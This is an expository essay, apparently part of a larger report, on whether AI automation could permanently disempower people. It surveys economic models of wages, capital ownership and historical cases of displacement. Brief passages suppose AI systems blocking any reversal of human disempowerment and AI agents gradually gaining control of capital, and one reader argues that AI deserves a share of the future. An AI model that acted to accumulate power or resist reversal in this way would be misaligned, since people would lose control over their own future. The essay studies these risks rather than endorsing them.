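People often delegate decisions without being disempowered, as when passengers let a pilot fly the plane or a city automates its waterworks. Sienicki and Sienicki propose that delegation amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. They accept that people in this condition could be numerous and prosperous.

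If a tax office lets AI assess every return, the change is not yet permanent, because parliament can still change the tax rules, courts can overturn an assessment, and the office can switch to another supplier or rehire its inspectors. After twenty years, however, there may be no inspectors left who know the work, and the rules may have grown too complicated for a judge to follow. Reversal would then be slow and expensive, but a determined government could still train new inspectors and write simpler rules. By the test, disempowerment becomes permanent only when no way to reverse it remains, for example because any government that tried would lose office or the AI systems would prevent it.

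*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without controlling the AI itself. In the tax office, citizens would still have the control that matters if they could decide who pays how much, even if no one could follow each calculation.

The test makes predictions of permanent loss hard to support. In *The Intelligence Curse*, the essay that preceded the joint series, Drago expected the outcome to become permanent one to five years after AI is better and cheaper than people at most work. To show this, he would need to explain why voters, courts and rival powers could never undo it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never can.

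Evidence from oil states suggests that people can sometimes regain lost influence. *Declining oil production leads to more democratic governments* reports that result for countries that have passed their peak of production. If their rulers became more accountable because they needed taxpayers again, a similar recovery would be unlikely with AI, because its revenue would not decline as oil revenue does. People would have to rely on checks on the government that they had kept while they were still needed, such as courts that could overrule it, or soldiers and engineers who could refuse its orders.

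## The view that trade and ownership will keep people provided for

Many economists doubt that people would go hungry if machines could do their jobs. Some expect people to keep finding work at decent pay, while others expect wages to collapse but most people to live well on investments and benefits. In *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2018), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz described two camps. "Techno-pessimists" regard AI as the latest wave of automation, which will destroy some jobs, create others and cause no lasting trouble. "Techno-optimists" expect machines eventually to think as well as people do, which would make human labour redundant. The labels refer to how much each camp expects of the technology, so the techno-pessimists are often less worried about jobs.

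### Why automation has raised wages so far

Machines now do almost everything people did for a living in 1800, yet workers have shared in the gains. Maxwell Tabarrok, in *AGI will not make labor worthless* (2025), points out that 50 to 60% of output has gone to workers for at least 200 years. He argues that the apparent fall in that share since the 1990s disappears once the figures include benefits such as health insurance. According to Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after adjusting for inflation.

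When machines made food cheaper, people had money left over for clothes and cars, and the clothing and car industries hired workers. Growing demand can even add jobs in the industry that automates. The printing press replaced most of the labour needed to make each copy of a book, and far more people then earned a living as authors.

Investment has also tended to make workers more valuable. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) uses hammers as an example. A third hammer is of little use to a person with two hands, so as the number of hammers grows, each one earns its owner less and wages rise.

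AI may also spread slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventing a method, building products with it and reorganising work around it are separate steps, and that the last can take decades. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect high-stakes institutions such as hospitals to adopt AI cautiously, and many people to move into jobs controlling it. Slow adoption would give workers and governments time to adjust, but it would not determine what happens once machines can do those jobs too.

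All this reassurance depends on production still needing people for something. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek said that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. Technology did create them while human labour was the economy's bottleneck.

### Trading with a machine that is better at everything

The principle of comparative advantage suggests that people would have something to sell even if machines were better at every task. Two parties can gain from trade as long as they differ in how much of one thing each must give up to produce another. Suppose a machine can write 20 contracts or give 4 haircuts in an hour, and a woman called Ana can write 1 contract or give 2 haircuts. The machine gives up 5 contracts for each haircut, while Ana gives up only half a contract.

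If they trade at 2 contracts per haircut, Ana can give two haircuts in an hour and receive 4 contracts, which would have taken her four hours to write. The machine spends 12 minutes on those contracts instead of the 30 minutes it would have needed for the haircuts, so both sides gain.

This trade is worth so much to Ana because the machine's time is scarce. If anyone can build another machine, competition pushes the price of a contract down to a twentieth of the cost of a machine-hour, and the price of a haircut down to a quarter. Ana's two haircuts then earn her half the cost of a machine-hour, whatever that is:

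| Cost of a machine-hour | Price of a contract | Price of a haircut | Ana's hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5 | $25 | $50 |
| $10 | $0.50 | $2.50 | $5 |
| $1 | $0.05 | $0.25 | $0.50 |

Ana's comparative advantage is the same in every row, and she always has work. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains that when one trading partner is large enough, it produces both goods, and its costs set their relative prices. A lower wage would hurt Ana only if some of what she buys, such as food or housing, did not become cheaper at the same rate.

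Her wage can fall to zero. Suppose a salon chair rents for $1 an hour and a machine-hour also costs $1. The machine uses the chair to give 4 haircuts an hour for $2, so haircuts sell for 50 cents. Ana's two haircuts bring in $1, which only covers the chair. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* includes this inefficient use of valuable inputs among its reasons for doubt, along with people's limited ability to adapt and the cost of arranging transactions. Charles Dillon's *On comparative advantage and AGI* also concludes that the principle doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one or pay above any particular level.

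### When machines and crops compete for land

Food might become more expensive while most other things became cheaper, because growing it takes land. A reasonable estimate is that 1,000 square metres can feed one person on a plain, mostly plant-based diet. At 3.5 tonnes of wheat per hectare, roughly the world average, a plot that size yields about 1.2 million kilocalories a year, and an adult needs about 900,000. The world currently uses about twice as much cropland per person.

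Solar panels on the same plot could supply an average of 10 kilowatts. This assumes 10 watts per square metre, which is realistic for a solar farm in a sunny place, allowing for nights and the gaps between panels.

Now suppose a machine that runs on 1 kilowatt can do all of Ana's work. The plot can either feed Ana or power ten such machines. If the plot rents for R a year, the land for one machine costs R/10, so no employer will pay Ana more than R/10. But the land that grows her food costs R, so her wage buys at most a tenth of the food she needs. Economic growth doesn't help, because a higher R raises her wage and her food bill in the same proportion.

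This result needs several assumptions:

- The machine replaces Ana completely, and no customer prefers a human.
- People keep building machines until land is what limits them, and chips, robots and panels cost almost nothing compared with the land.
- Landowners can switch freely between crops and panels, so farmers have to match what machine owners pay.

If the hardware for each machine cost another 0.9R a year, Ana could earn R, just enough to eat. She could also afford food if each machine needed 10 kilowatts, or if the law reserved enough farmland for food. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so if factories could turn a tenth of the electricity they used into food energy, Ana would need 1 kilowatt, or 100 square metres of panels, which her wage would cover.

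Land is also far from being the main limit today. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, and they think this share may stay low for a long time.

The result changes if Ana owns land. If she owns 900 square metres, the 0.9R she receives in rent and her wage of 0.1R exactly pay for her food. If she owns a hectare, she receives 10.1R in rent and wages, and competition from the machines makes her rich.

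### What the formal models find

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz model machines that replace workers. Output rises, but wages can fall while the owners of capital and other scarce inputs gain. Under plausible conditions, the winners gain enough that taxing them could compensate the losers without discouraging production. Korinek and Stiglitz consider it rational for workers to resist the technology if nobody compensates them. They also speculate about a "Malthusian destiny" caused by superhuman machines. Thomas Malthus argued that population grows until wages barely keep people alive, and in this scenario the growing population would include machines.

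*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines gradually take over harder tasks. Production needs every task, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

A small example shows how this affects wages. An economy needs equal amounts of 100 tasks and has 60 machines and 40 workers, all equally productive. When machines can do 50 of the tasks, the 40 workers have to cover the other 50, so workers are scarce and earn more than machines do. When machines can do 70, only 30 tasks need people. Ten workers end up on tasks that machines can also do, and competition pulls every worker's wage down to what a machine earns. Suppose investors then build another 100 machines. Doubling the amount of every task would now take 60 workers for the 30 human tasks, but there are only 40, so workers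 become scarce again and wages recover.

Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. But if machines can do all 100 tasks, no number of extra machines will make workers scarce again. In the full model, wages can rise forever if enough very complex tasks always remain for people to do, and they collapse if none do. When Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and within 5, output grew about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario, but wages collapsed. In another simulation, a burst of automation depressed wages until investment caught up. Fixed resources such as minerals worsened the outlook for wages.

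Restrepo assumes that computers will be able to do any work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing. He separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and food, from "supplementary" work that the economy can grow without, such as crafts and hospitality. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. A worker can earn at most the cost of the computing that would replace her. Her wage levels off while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

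That ceiling could be high for some time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers could together perform about 10^21. By those figures, the computers matched 1,000 to 100,000 brains. He also cites a long-run limit of 10^54. At that level, computing power would be so abundant that human work would hardly add to it.

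Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AGI, produce things the old way and earn their old wages. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for scarce resources such as land. He expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, but even if it doesn't, he says, wages and land rents together would rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". People as a whole do own the land, but Ana owns none, so she would not receive any of the rent.

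Restrepo's starting point also has no machines, which helps explain why he is more hopeful than Korinek and Suh. Workers in a real zone would need trucks and tools, and their owners might earn more by lending them to AI companies. Restrepo's result also covers total wages, so workers in some trades could still suffer sudden losses. Such losses are most likely if computing power is already plentiful when someone works out how to automate those workers' last remaining task.

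### The exchange between Barnett and Tabarrok

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (January 2025), Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI guessed that wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Subsistence level is the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. Barnett said he did not expect people to starve, because they could have income other than wages.

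Barnett uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

L is labour, K is capital such as factories, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, so it is proportional to A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c.

Suppose, for illustration, that the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and that AI makes labour 100 times as plentiful. If nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84%. If capital also grows 100-fold, the wage falls by only 37%, and a 58% rise in productivity from better technology would offset that. A shortage of capital could therefore cause a large but temporary drop in wages, while a shortage of land causes a smaller drop that lasts until technology makes up for it.

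In a world without AGI, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and labor becomes scarcer. Machines would remove that floor, since they can work at any wage that covers their energy and upkeep. Barnett accepts that better technology could raise wages for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that wages must eventually stop rising, but it is very weak evidence about the next 20 or 100 years. His odds are therefore mainly a judgement about how soon AI will arrive and run into physical limits.

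In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) replied that Barnett treats AI as a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute that did the work of ten programmers would also have to do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even workers with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes for each other. Tabarrok expects people to specialise and produce more, since AI will be much better at some tasks than at others.

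Wages still have a ceiling when machines are imperfect substitutes for workers. The machine in the haircut example is 20 times as good as Ana at contracts and only twice as good at haircuts, so it is not a perfect substitute in Tabarrok's sense, but her wage still cannot exceed half the cost of a machine-hour. Restrepo's machines also vary in how well they do different tasks, and the ceiling applies there too. Uneven ability protects workers only while machine time is expensive or machines cannot do some tasks at all.

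Tabarrok accepts that people could produce more and still earn less, if the price of what they make falls faster than their output rises. He expects technology and investment to prevent that, as they have in the past. Better tools would help Ana only if they improved her work more than a machine's. He also expects the owners of AI to spend much of their new income on things people make. He says his argument would fail if robots became as versatile as people without bringing much faster growth, or if everyone spent their money on status goods in virtual worlds that only AI could produce.

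### The comparison with horses

The United States had about 4 million horses and mules in 1840 and more than 21 million in 1900. Railways spread across the country in those years and created work for horses, which delivered the freight that trains brought to stations. The number of horses and mules peaked at about 26 million around 1915 and fell to about 3 million by 1960. Anyone extrapolating in 1900 from the previous 60 years would have expected machines to keep increasing the demand for horses.

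This makes the long record of rising wages less reassuring. Machines complemented horses for decades, until engines could do nearly everything horses were used for. Tabarrok explains that engines also made transport and food so cheap that a horse's work no longer covered its upkeep.

People differ from horses in other respects. Farmers still earned a living after food became cheap because, unlike horses, they could drive tractors. The number of horses fell because their owners bred fewer and sent others to slaughter, while people decide for themselves whether to have children. Horses also owned nothing and received none of the income from tractors. The comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to what could happen to demand for human labour, but not to what would happen to people who have property, votes or relatives with money.

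Horse numbers have partly recovered since 1960, to around 7 million, mainly because people enjoy riding. Some human work may survive for a similar reason. People still pay to watch chess grandmasters, although programs play better and cost far less. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, names the "relational sector", where customers value the work because a person does it, as one thing that may stay scarce. Korinek and Suh find that if society reserves enough such "nostalgic jobs" for people, for instance as priests and judges, wages can keep growing even when full automation is possible.

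The ceiling on wages does not apply to work that customers want a person to do, because a machine doing the same task would not give them the same product. It is hard to predict how much of this work there would be. Restrepo doubts that parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. Customers would also need money, so most of these jobs would depend on the tastes of the machines' owners, who would have most of the money.

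### Who owns the machines

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, perhaps below subsistence, but still make most people vastly better off, because people also have income from investments and other sources. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, so they have an interest in this being true.

Ownership is now extremely unequal. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and that in 2022 about 42% owned no shares. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares held by American households, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the poorer half owns 1%.

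Suppose 100 households with that distribution share $1 million a year in dividends. The richest household receives $540,000, and the poorest 50 receive an average of $200 each. Dividends would have to grow 100-fold for the poorest 50 to average $20,000, and even that would not be enough if food and housing had become much more expensive. Full automation may make such growth possible, but until dividends grew that much, the poorer half would need wages or government help.

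Homes make up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but they would not help much, because an ordinary house contributes nothing to building or running robots. Trammell and Patel observe that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might become valuable if companies filled the world with solar panels. But a family that sold its house to buy pasture would lose its place to live.

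Trammell and Patel expect the wealth gap to widen. In the past, when rich people saved more, the extra capital lowered returns and raised wages. That would stop happening once machines could produce without workers. Rich people also tend to earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies that ordinary savers can't. If one family earns 10% a year and another earns 8%, and both reinvest everything, the ratio between their fortunes grows 2.5-fold in 50 years. But the poorer family's fortune also grows 47-fold, so a widening gap doesn't necessarily make anyone poor.

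People in poor countries have more to fear. Those countries have been catching up by importing equipment and putting cheap labour to better use, which would no longer work if labour were unnecessary. Many of their people own very little, and foreigners own much of the wealth there, including about half of South Africa's natural resources. American shareholders could grow enormously rich without any of the money reaching people in poor countries.

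The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) thinks Trammell and Patel describe an extreme case. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht argues that labour's share of income reaches zero only if machines can replace people perfectly in every task, or if investment stays profitable however much capital already exists. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes equipment obsolete. If computer chips lose 30% of their value each year, an investor who wants a 5% return needs them to earn 35%. Albrecht thinks capital's share could rise to 60 or 70% and then stop.

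Labour's share of income is a poor measure of whether people can live on their pay, though. Restrepo's model implies that wages could be high while making up almost none of a very large economy. Most workers could also be badly off even if labour kept 30% of income. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while automation sharply devalues everyone else's work.

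### Whether owners would keep their share

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) argues that people would lose most of their share even if they owned all the capital at the start and nobody broke the law. He cites the landed aristocracy as a precedent. It controlled most of Europe's capital and politics before the Industrial Revolution but had lost its dominance 100 to 200 years later, in many countries peacefully.

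Most of the new wealth came from factories and railways, not farmland. Landowners could in principle have bought a stake in every new industry, but many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Millidge thinks investors would find it just as hard to own a piece of everything in an AI economy. Shareholders also have trouble controlling managers who know the business much better than they do, and AI managers would know more and act faster than human ones.

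Even small losses of ownership add up. If people start with all of the economy's capital and lose 1% of their share to AI systems in each round of growth, they own half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners usually keep less than half of their share in each round. At that rate, people would own less than 0.1% after ten rounds. Their wealth also depends on how fast the economy grows. If the economy doubles in each round and people keep exactly half of their share, they stay as rich as they were.

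AI systems could gain what people lose only if they owned property or controlled it in practice. In the LessWrong discussion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one reader points out that the law does not recognise AI property rights. Millidge himself sees little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that act on nobody's behalf. He thinks such agents are more likely to come from mistakes, hostile people, or companies gradually giving their systems more autonomy.

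Another reader objects that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others reply that this counts only the families that survived and leaves out the French royal family and the many minor landowners who lost their rents. Nobody in the discussion has figures on what happened to the landowning class as a whole. The history of the aristocracy is therefore good evidence that owners can lose power over an economy they once dominated, but weak evidence that they end up poor.

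Another reply, similar to Christiano's objection to Critch, is that people would probably keep most of the capital if they had AI systems that served them faithfully and were as capable as any others. One reader compares this to an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats had their own share of the industrialists and workers, who were devoted to enriching the aristocrats. This is a strong answer to Millidge if such systems exist, but it means that people's continued ownership depends on solving the alignment problem. Another reader agrees with Millidge's forecast but doesn't think the outcome would be bad if it happened peacefully, because AI systems might deserve a share of the future much as children do.

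Governments can seize property, as the oil companies found. But Trammell and Patel think citizens could keep political power after their labour lost its value, because people can have power by being able to do damage as well as by being needed. A commenter on their essay replies that this would give governments a reason to want fewer people, or people with less freedom.

Millidge expects living standards to rise during the transition, and governments to pass on some of the surplus to people who no longer work. He thinks humanity's long-term survival depends on how intensely AI systems compete with each other and how much they need the same resources as people.

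## What past technologies did to the people they displaced

Over the past two centuries, machines took over one kind of work after another. Most people grew richer, which is largely why people are optimistic about AI and jobs, but some populations fared far worse than the average. Three of the four cases below involve nineteenth-century British industry, which bought leather from the American plains and wool from Australia, and replaced its own handloom weavers with machines. The fourth is the spread of industrial robots through American factories from the 1990s.

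### Bison on the Great Plains

The peoples of the Great Plains had hunted bison for at least 10,000 years. They ate the meat, made clothes and tents from the hides, made tools from the bones, and mixed dried meat with fat and berries into pemmican, which kept for years. In the mid-1860s, 10 to 15 million bison were left. White traders had little use for most of them, because the meat spoiled before it reached a city and the hides sold only as fur robes, which required the thick winter coat.

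In 1870 or 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a cheap way to turn bison hides into leather suited to boot soles and the belts that drove factory machinery. *Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor, 2011) estimates that the United States exported about six million bison hides between 1871 and 1883. Because hunters wasted many animals, supplying those hides meant killing almost nine million bison. By the late 1880s, fewer than 100 wild bison remained in the Great Plains states.

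American trade records did not list bison hides separately, so Taylor had to infer how many were exported. One of his checks compared Britain and France with Canada, where he found no sign of commercial bison tanning. As hunters destroyed the southern herd, the American share of raw hides imported by Britain and France rose almost 5 percentage points from near zero, but Canada's imports showed no similar surge.

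The glut of bison hides hardly moved their price, because bison leather was a good substitute for cattle leather and, even in the peak year of 1875, bison made up only 3 to 4% of the world's hide exports. A falling price would normally have driven hunters out of business, but hunting stayed profitable until the animals became too hard to find. In Taylor's illustration, a herd of 7.5 million could have replaced about 750,000 animals a year. Exports in 1875 exceeded a million hides, which at the average rate of waste means hunters killed about 1.5 million bison that year.

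The tanners and hide hunters wanted leather, and the hunger that followed was not their aim. Some American officials welcomed it. Columbus Delano, the Secretary of the Interior, wrote in 1873 that he "would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo", because Native Americans would then depend on farming sooner. In June 1874 Congress passed a bill that let only Native hunters kill female bison on federal land, but President Grant blocked it by leaving it unsigned. The government could regulate a hunt, since it limited the seal harvest on Alaska's Pribilof Islands to 100,000 animals a year.

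It is less clear how much of the killing the army did. Nobody has found secret orders to exterminate the herds, and Taylor points out that the surviving accounts describe soldiers shooting tens or hundreds of bison, not millions. Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2023), in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, give the army a larger role. Generals encouraged their troops to kill bison, and soldiers may have helped finish off the northern herd to weaken nations whose treaties gave them hunting rights in its range. Hunting for the export trade probably killed most of the bison, and official hostility probably explains much of the failure to protect the rest. An official who hoped that hunger would force people onto farms intended the harm as a means to that end.

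Feir and colleagues measured the effect of losing the bison by comparing Native nations that had relied on bison with nations that never had. Both groups lived through colonisation, so the comparison separates this effect from much of the harm they shared. The results therefore leave out that harm.

The earliest evidence is height, which reflects how well people ate as children. Between 1889 and 1903, a team led by the anthropologist Franz Boas measured thousands of Native Americans, and Feir and colleagues used nearly 9,000 of those records. Before the bison were slaughtered, members of the bison nations were about 2.7 centimetres taller than other Native Americans. Those born after the bison were gone lost 2 to 3 centimetres relative to the others, which erased nearly all of that advantage. The result holds after allowing for wars, railways, land cessions and white settlement. The estimate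 may understate the loss, because the children who would have grown up shortest may have died before anyone could measure them.

In the 1900 census, the share of children still alive was about 16 percentage points lower for mothers from bison nations who were born after the slaughter began than for comparable mothers elsewhere. Working-age men from these nations were 19 percentage points less likely to report an occupation. These two results are weaker evidence than the one for height because they compare the nations at a single date, so some of the gap could predate the slaughter.

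From 1945 to 2019, income per person was still about 25% lower on the reservations of nations that had relied on bison than on other reservations, a gap of roughly $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars. Differences in farmland or self-government do not explain the gap, nor do the dust storms of the 1930s or the federal law that broke up reservation land into private plots.

People who lose a livelihood usually move or take up other work, but the bison nations could do little of either. They generally needed a government agent's permission to leave the reservation. The government financed little besides farming, and some agents obstructed cattle ranching, which would have suited the land and people's skills. Nations closer to a bank in 1870 later moved more into manufacturing, mining and construction, and their incomes recovered further. Places with banks were probably better off in other ways too,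 although Feir and colleagues got similar results after accounting for each area's 1870 population density.

Canada's smaller herd had disappeared by 1879, even without the export trade in hides. Native hunters and the Métis, a people of mixed Native and European descent, killed the animals for their own food, winter robes and the pemmican that fed the Hudson's Bay Company's boat crews. Some of the hunters therefore helped destroy their own livelihood, and each had good reason to keep hunting as long as others did.

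### Sheep and murnong in Victoria

British settlers founded Melbourne in 1835 and spread across the surrounding grasslands with sheep, whose wool went largely to British mills. These grasslands also fed the Aboriginal people of what became the colony of Victoria. Much of their food was murnong, or yam daisy, a small plant with soft tubers just below the surface. Gott (2008), in *Indigenous use of plants in south-eastern Australia*, found that murnong appears in early records more often than any other staple. People could dig roots nearly all year, while fruits and seeds were seasonal. They also burned patches of land every three to five years, which kept the ground open for murnong and other food plants.

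Edward Curr, who settled on the northern plains in the 1840s, wrote that several thousand of his sheep learned to root up murnong tubers with their noses and mostly lived on them for the first year. After that the plant became scarce. Murnong had vanished around Melbourne within five years of the city's founding. Moonin-Moonin, an Aboriginal man from the Goulburn area, complained at about that time that sheep and cattle had eaten it all.

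This was resource displacement, because sheep and people ate the same roots. It was also niche displacement, because grazing and the end of regular burning changed the land where the plant had grown. The settlers intended to take the land, but they did not bring sheep to starve anyone, so the loss of the tubers was a side effect of deliberate dispossession.

Estimates of the population's decline vary widely. A historian quoted on So That We Remember's *february twentyseven* gives about 10,000 people in 1834–35 and 1,907 in 1853, a fall of about 80%. Mulvaney, in *Anthropology in Victoria 100 Years Ago*, used contemporaries' lower estimate of more than 5,000 in 1835 and about 2,000 in 1861, a fall of at least 60%. Smith (2008), in *Fractional Identities*, argues that the population was at least 15,000 before British occupation, though some of the decline from that figure may have come before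 1835. Noel Butlin's demographic modelling suggests as many as 50,000 people in 1788, more than half of whom died when smallpox struck around 1790.

According to figures reproduced by Pascoe (2024), 49 frontier massacres in Victoria also killed 1,045 Aboriginal people and 8 colonists. If the Aboriginal population fell by about 8,000, massacres account for roughly an eighth of the decline. Killings too small to count as massacres would add to that. Disease, hunger and a falling birth rate explain the rest, but nobody has been able to separate their effects, and no study of Victoria resembles the one on the bison nations.

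The causes also worsened one another. Hungry people took settlers' sheep and flour, settlers retaliated, and malnourished people were less able to survive infections. Melbourne's Old Treasury Building, now a museum, lists farming, violence and disease together as causes and describes starvation among people who had lost their land and food. The murnong case is therefore good evidence that a new form of land use can destroy a staple food in a few years, but poor evidence of how many deaths that loss caused by itself.

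Smith, McCalman and Anderson (2006), in *Depopulation, disappearance and resurgence*, report that the death rate fell and the birth rate rose on the reserves the colony set up in the 1860s. After only a few years, the authorities began requiring people of mixed descent to leave the reserves and merge with the colony's general population.

### Handloom weavers in Britain

Handloom weavers at first gained from machines. Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, while people still wove it by hand, so weavers were scarce and well paid. Thousands entered the trade, which was easy to learn. In *The Age of Revolution* (1962), the historian Eric Hobsbawm gives the weekly wage of a weaver in Bolton as 33 shillings in 1795, 14 shillings in 1815 and about 5 shillings and 6 pence around 1830. Prices were similar at the start and end of that period, so most of the fall was a loss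 of purchasing power.

More than two-thirds of the fall in Bolton wages had happened by 1815, before power looms were common. Britain had only about 2,400 of them in 1813. Duncan Bythell, in *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), stresses how crowded the trade had become, and the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 sent soldiers home to look for work. Power looms harmed the weavers later. By 1833 there were about 100,000 of them, and cheap factory cloth kept weavers' pay from recovering. Power looms then replaced most of the handloom work. The economic historian George Henry Wood estimated that the number of cotton handloom weavers fell from about 240,000 in the 1820s to 43,000 in 1850.

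Over roughly the same years, employment in cotton factories rose from about 126,000 to 331,000. But mill owners mostly hired women and children, who cost less, and a fifty-year-old weaver had little chance of a job there, though his children often got one. The trade shrank largely because young people stopped entering it and older weavers died.

This was role displacement, and the mill owners intended to replace the weavers but not to impoverish them. Weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage, which the House of Commons refused in 1808. Few weavers could vote, and unions were illegal until 1824. In 1826 crowds in Lancashire smashed more than 1,000 power looms. Soldiers suppressed the riots, and the machines kept spreading.

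Whether workers in general suffered is more disputed. According to Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009), output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen argues that the new technology made capital scarce and profitable, so owners took most of the gains until their reinvested profits had built up enough capital to raise wages. Korinek and Suh's simulation of a burst of automation shows the same pattern.

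Other economic historians find larger early gains. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson (1983), in *English Workers' Living Standards during the Industrial Revolution*, estimated that manual workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Much of the disagreement is about prices, because an index that gives more weight to goods that became cheaper makes real wages look higher. Charles Feinstein (1998) recalculated wages and prices in *Pessimism Perpetuated* and found an improvement of less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf (2019) argue in *Unreal Wages?* that daily wages are misleading because people began working more days a year. Men on annual contracts did better, though some of their extra income was pay for extra work.

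Even if Allen is right, machines may not have caused the whole pause. England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, a long war raised taxes and food prices, and from 1815 the Corn Laws kept out cheap foreign grain. Average workers also fared much better than the weavers. They waited decades for a share of the gains, but a Bolton weaver lost about five-sixths of his pay.

### Robots in American factories

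Economists have enough data on industrial robots to estimate the effects of one machine with much less guesswork. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. Robots might have gone to places that were already in trouble, so the study relied on how fast the same industries had adopted robots in several European countries. An American town that made car parts therefore counted as more exposed than one that made furniture, whatever its own factories chose to do.

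One more robot per thousand workers, about the increase over the period, lowered the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The fall in employment amounts to around 400,000 jobs nationally. Total American employment rose by more than 25 million in those years, so the losses hardly show in national figures. In the places most exposed to robots, the losses were several times larger than average. Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for imports from China, which were also closing factories at the time.

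*Death by Robots?* (2022), by Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Atheendar Venkataramani, used a similar method to study deaths. For each additional robot per thousand workers, about 8 more men and 4 more women per 100,000 aged 45 to 54 died each year. For men, that is a rise of roughly 1.5% from the 2000 death rate of about 540 per 100,000. If the local estimates carry over to the whole country, one additional robot per thousand workers meant roughly 2,500 extra deaths a year in this age group.

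Drug overdoses and suicides made up part of the increase. A factory closure can lead to overdoses only if drugs are available, and the supply of prescription opioids grew rapidly in the same period. The effects on middle-aged men were weaker in states with more generous unemployment benefits and public health insurance, which suggests that much of the harm was avoidable.

German factories installed many more robots per worker than American ones. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs in Germany but that new service jobs offset the loss. Many workers moved to different work with the same employer, while young people entering the labour market found fewer openings in manufacturing. The same machine can therefore do quite different amounts of harm, depending on what other work people can do and who bears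 the burden of the change.

### How the cases compare

| | Bison | Murnong | Handloom weavers | US robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of displacement | Resource, then role | Resource and niche | Role | Role |
| Intent | Hunters wanted hides; some officials wanted the hunger | Settlers meant to take the land, not to destroy the tubers | Owners meant to replace weavers, not to impoverish them | Firms meant to save labour |
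| Size of harm | Child survival about 16 points lower in 1900; incomes still 25% lower | Population fell by 60 to 80% or more, from several causes | Pay in Bolton down by about five-sixths; some 200,000 jobs gone by 1850 | About 400,000 jobs; wages 0.42% lower; more deaths in middle age |
| Who gained | Tanners, hide hunters, factories, and settlers who took the land | Sheep owners and British wool mills | Mill owners, buyers of cloth, many factory workers | Manufacturers and their customers |
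| What ended or eased it | The herds ran out; credit helped some nations recover | Reserves, for a time | Young people left the trade | Benefits, health insurance and other jobs |

The first two cases were far deadlier than the others, and they were the only two in which a colonising power was taking the land. Conquest may explain much of the difference. A government that wanted the Plains nations to prosper could have enforced their treaties, fed people while they adjusted and lent them money for cattle. A purely incidental loss of the bison would very probably have done less harm, though it is hard to say how much less.

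### What a list of disasters leaves out

This section includes these four cases because they went badly. Thousands of technologies have taken over people's work, but most caused no famine, and historians haven't studied them. The four cases show that displacement can ruin a population, but not how often it does.

Most displacement probably looks more like what happened to telephone operators than like the slaughter of the bison. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women when AT&T began replacing it with mechanical switching around 1920. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that made the change at different times. Young women who came of age afterwards were just as likely to have a job, often as secretaries or in restaurants. But women who were already operators were more likely to have lower-paid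 work or none ten years later.

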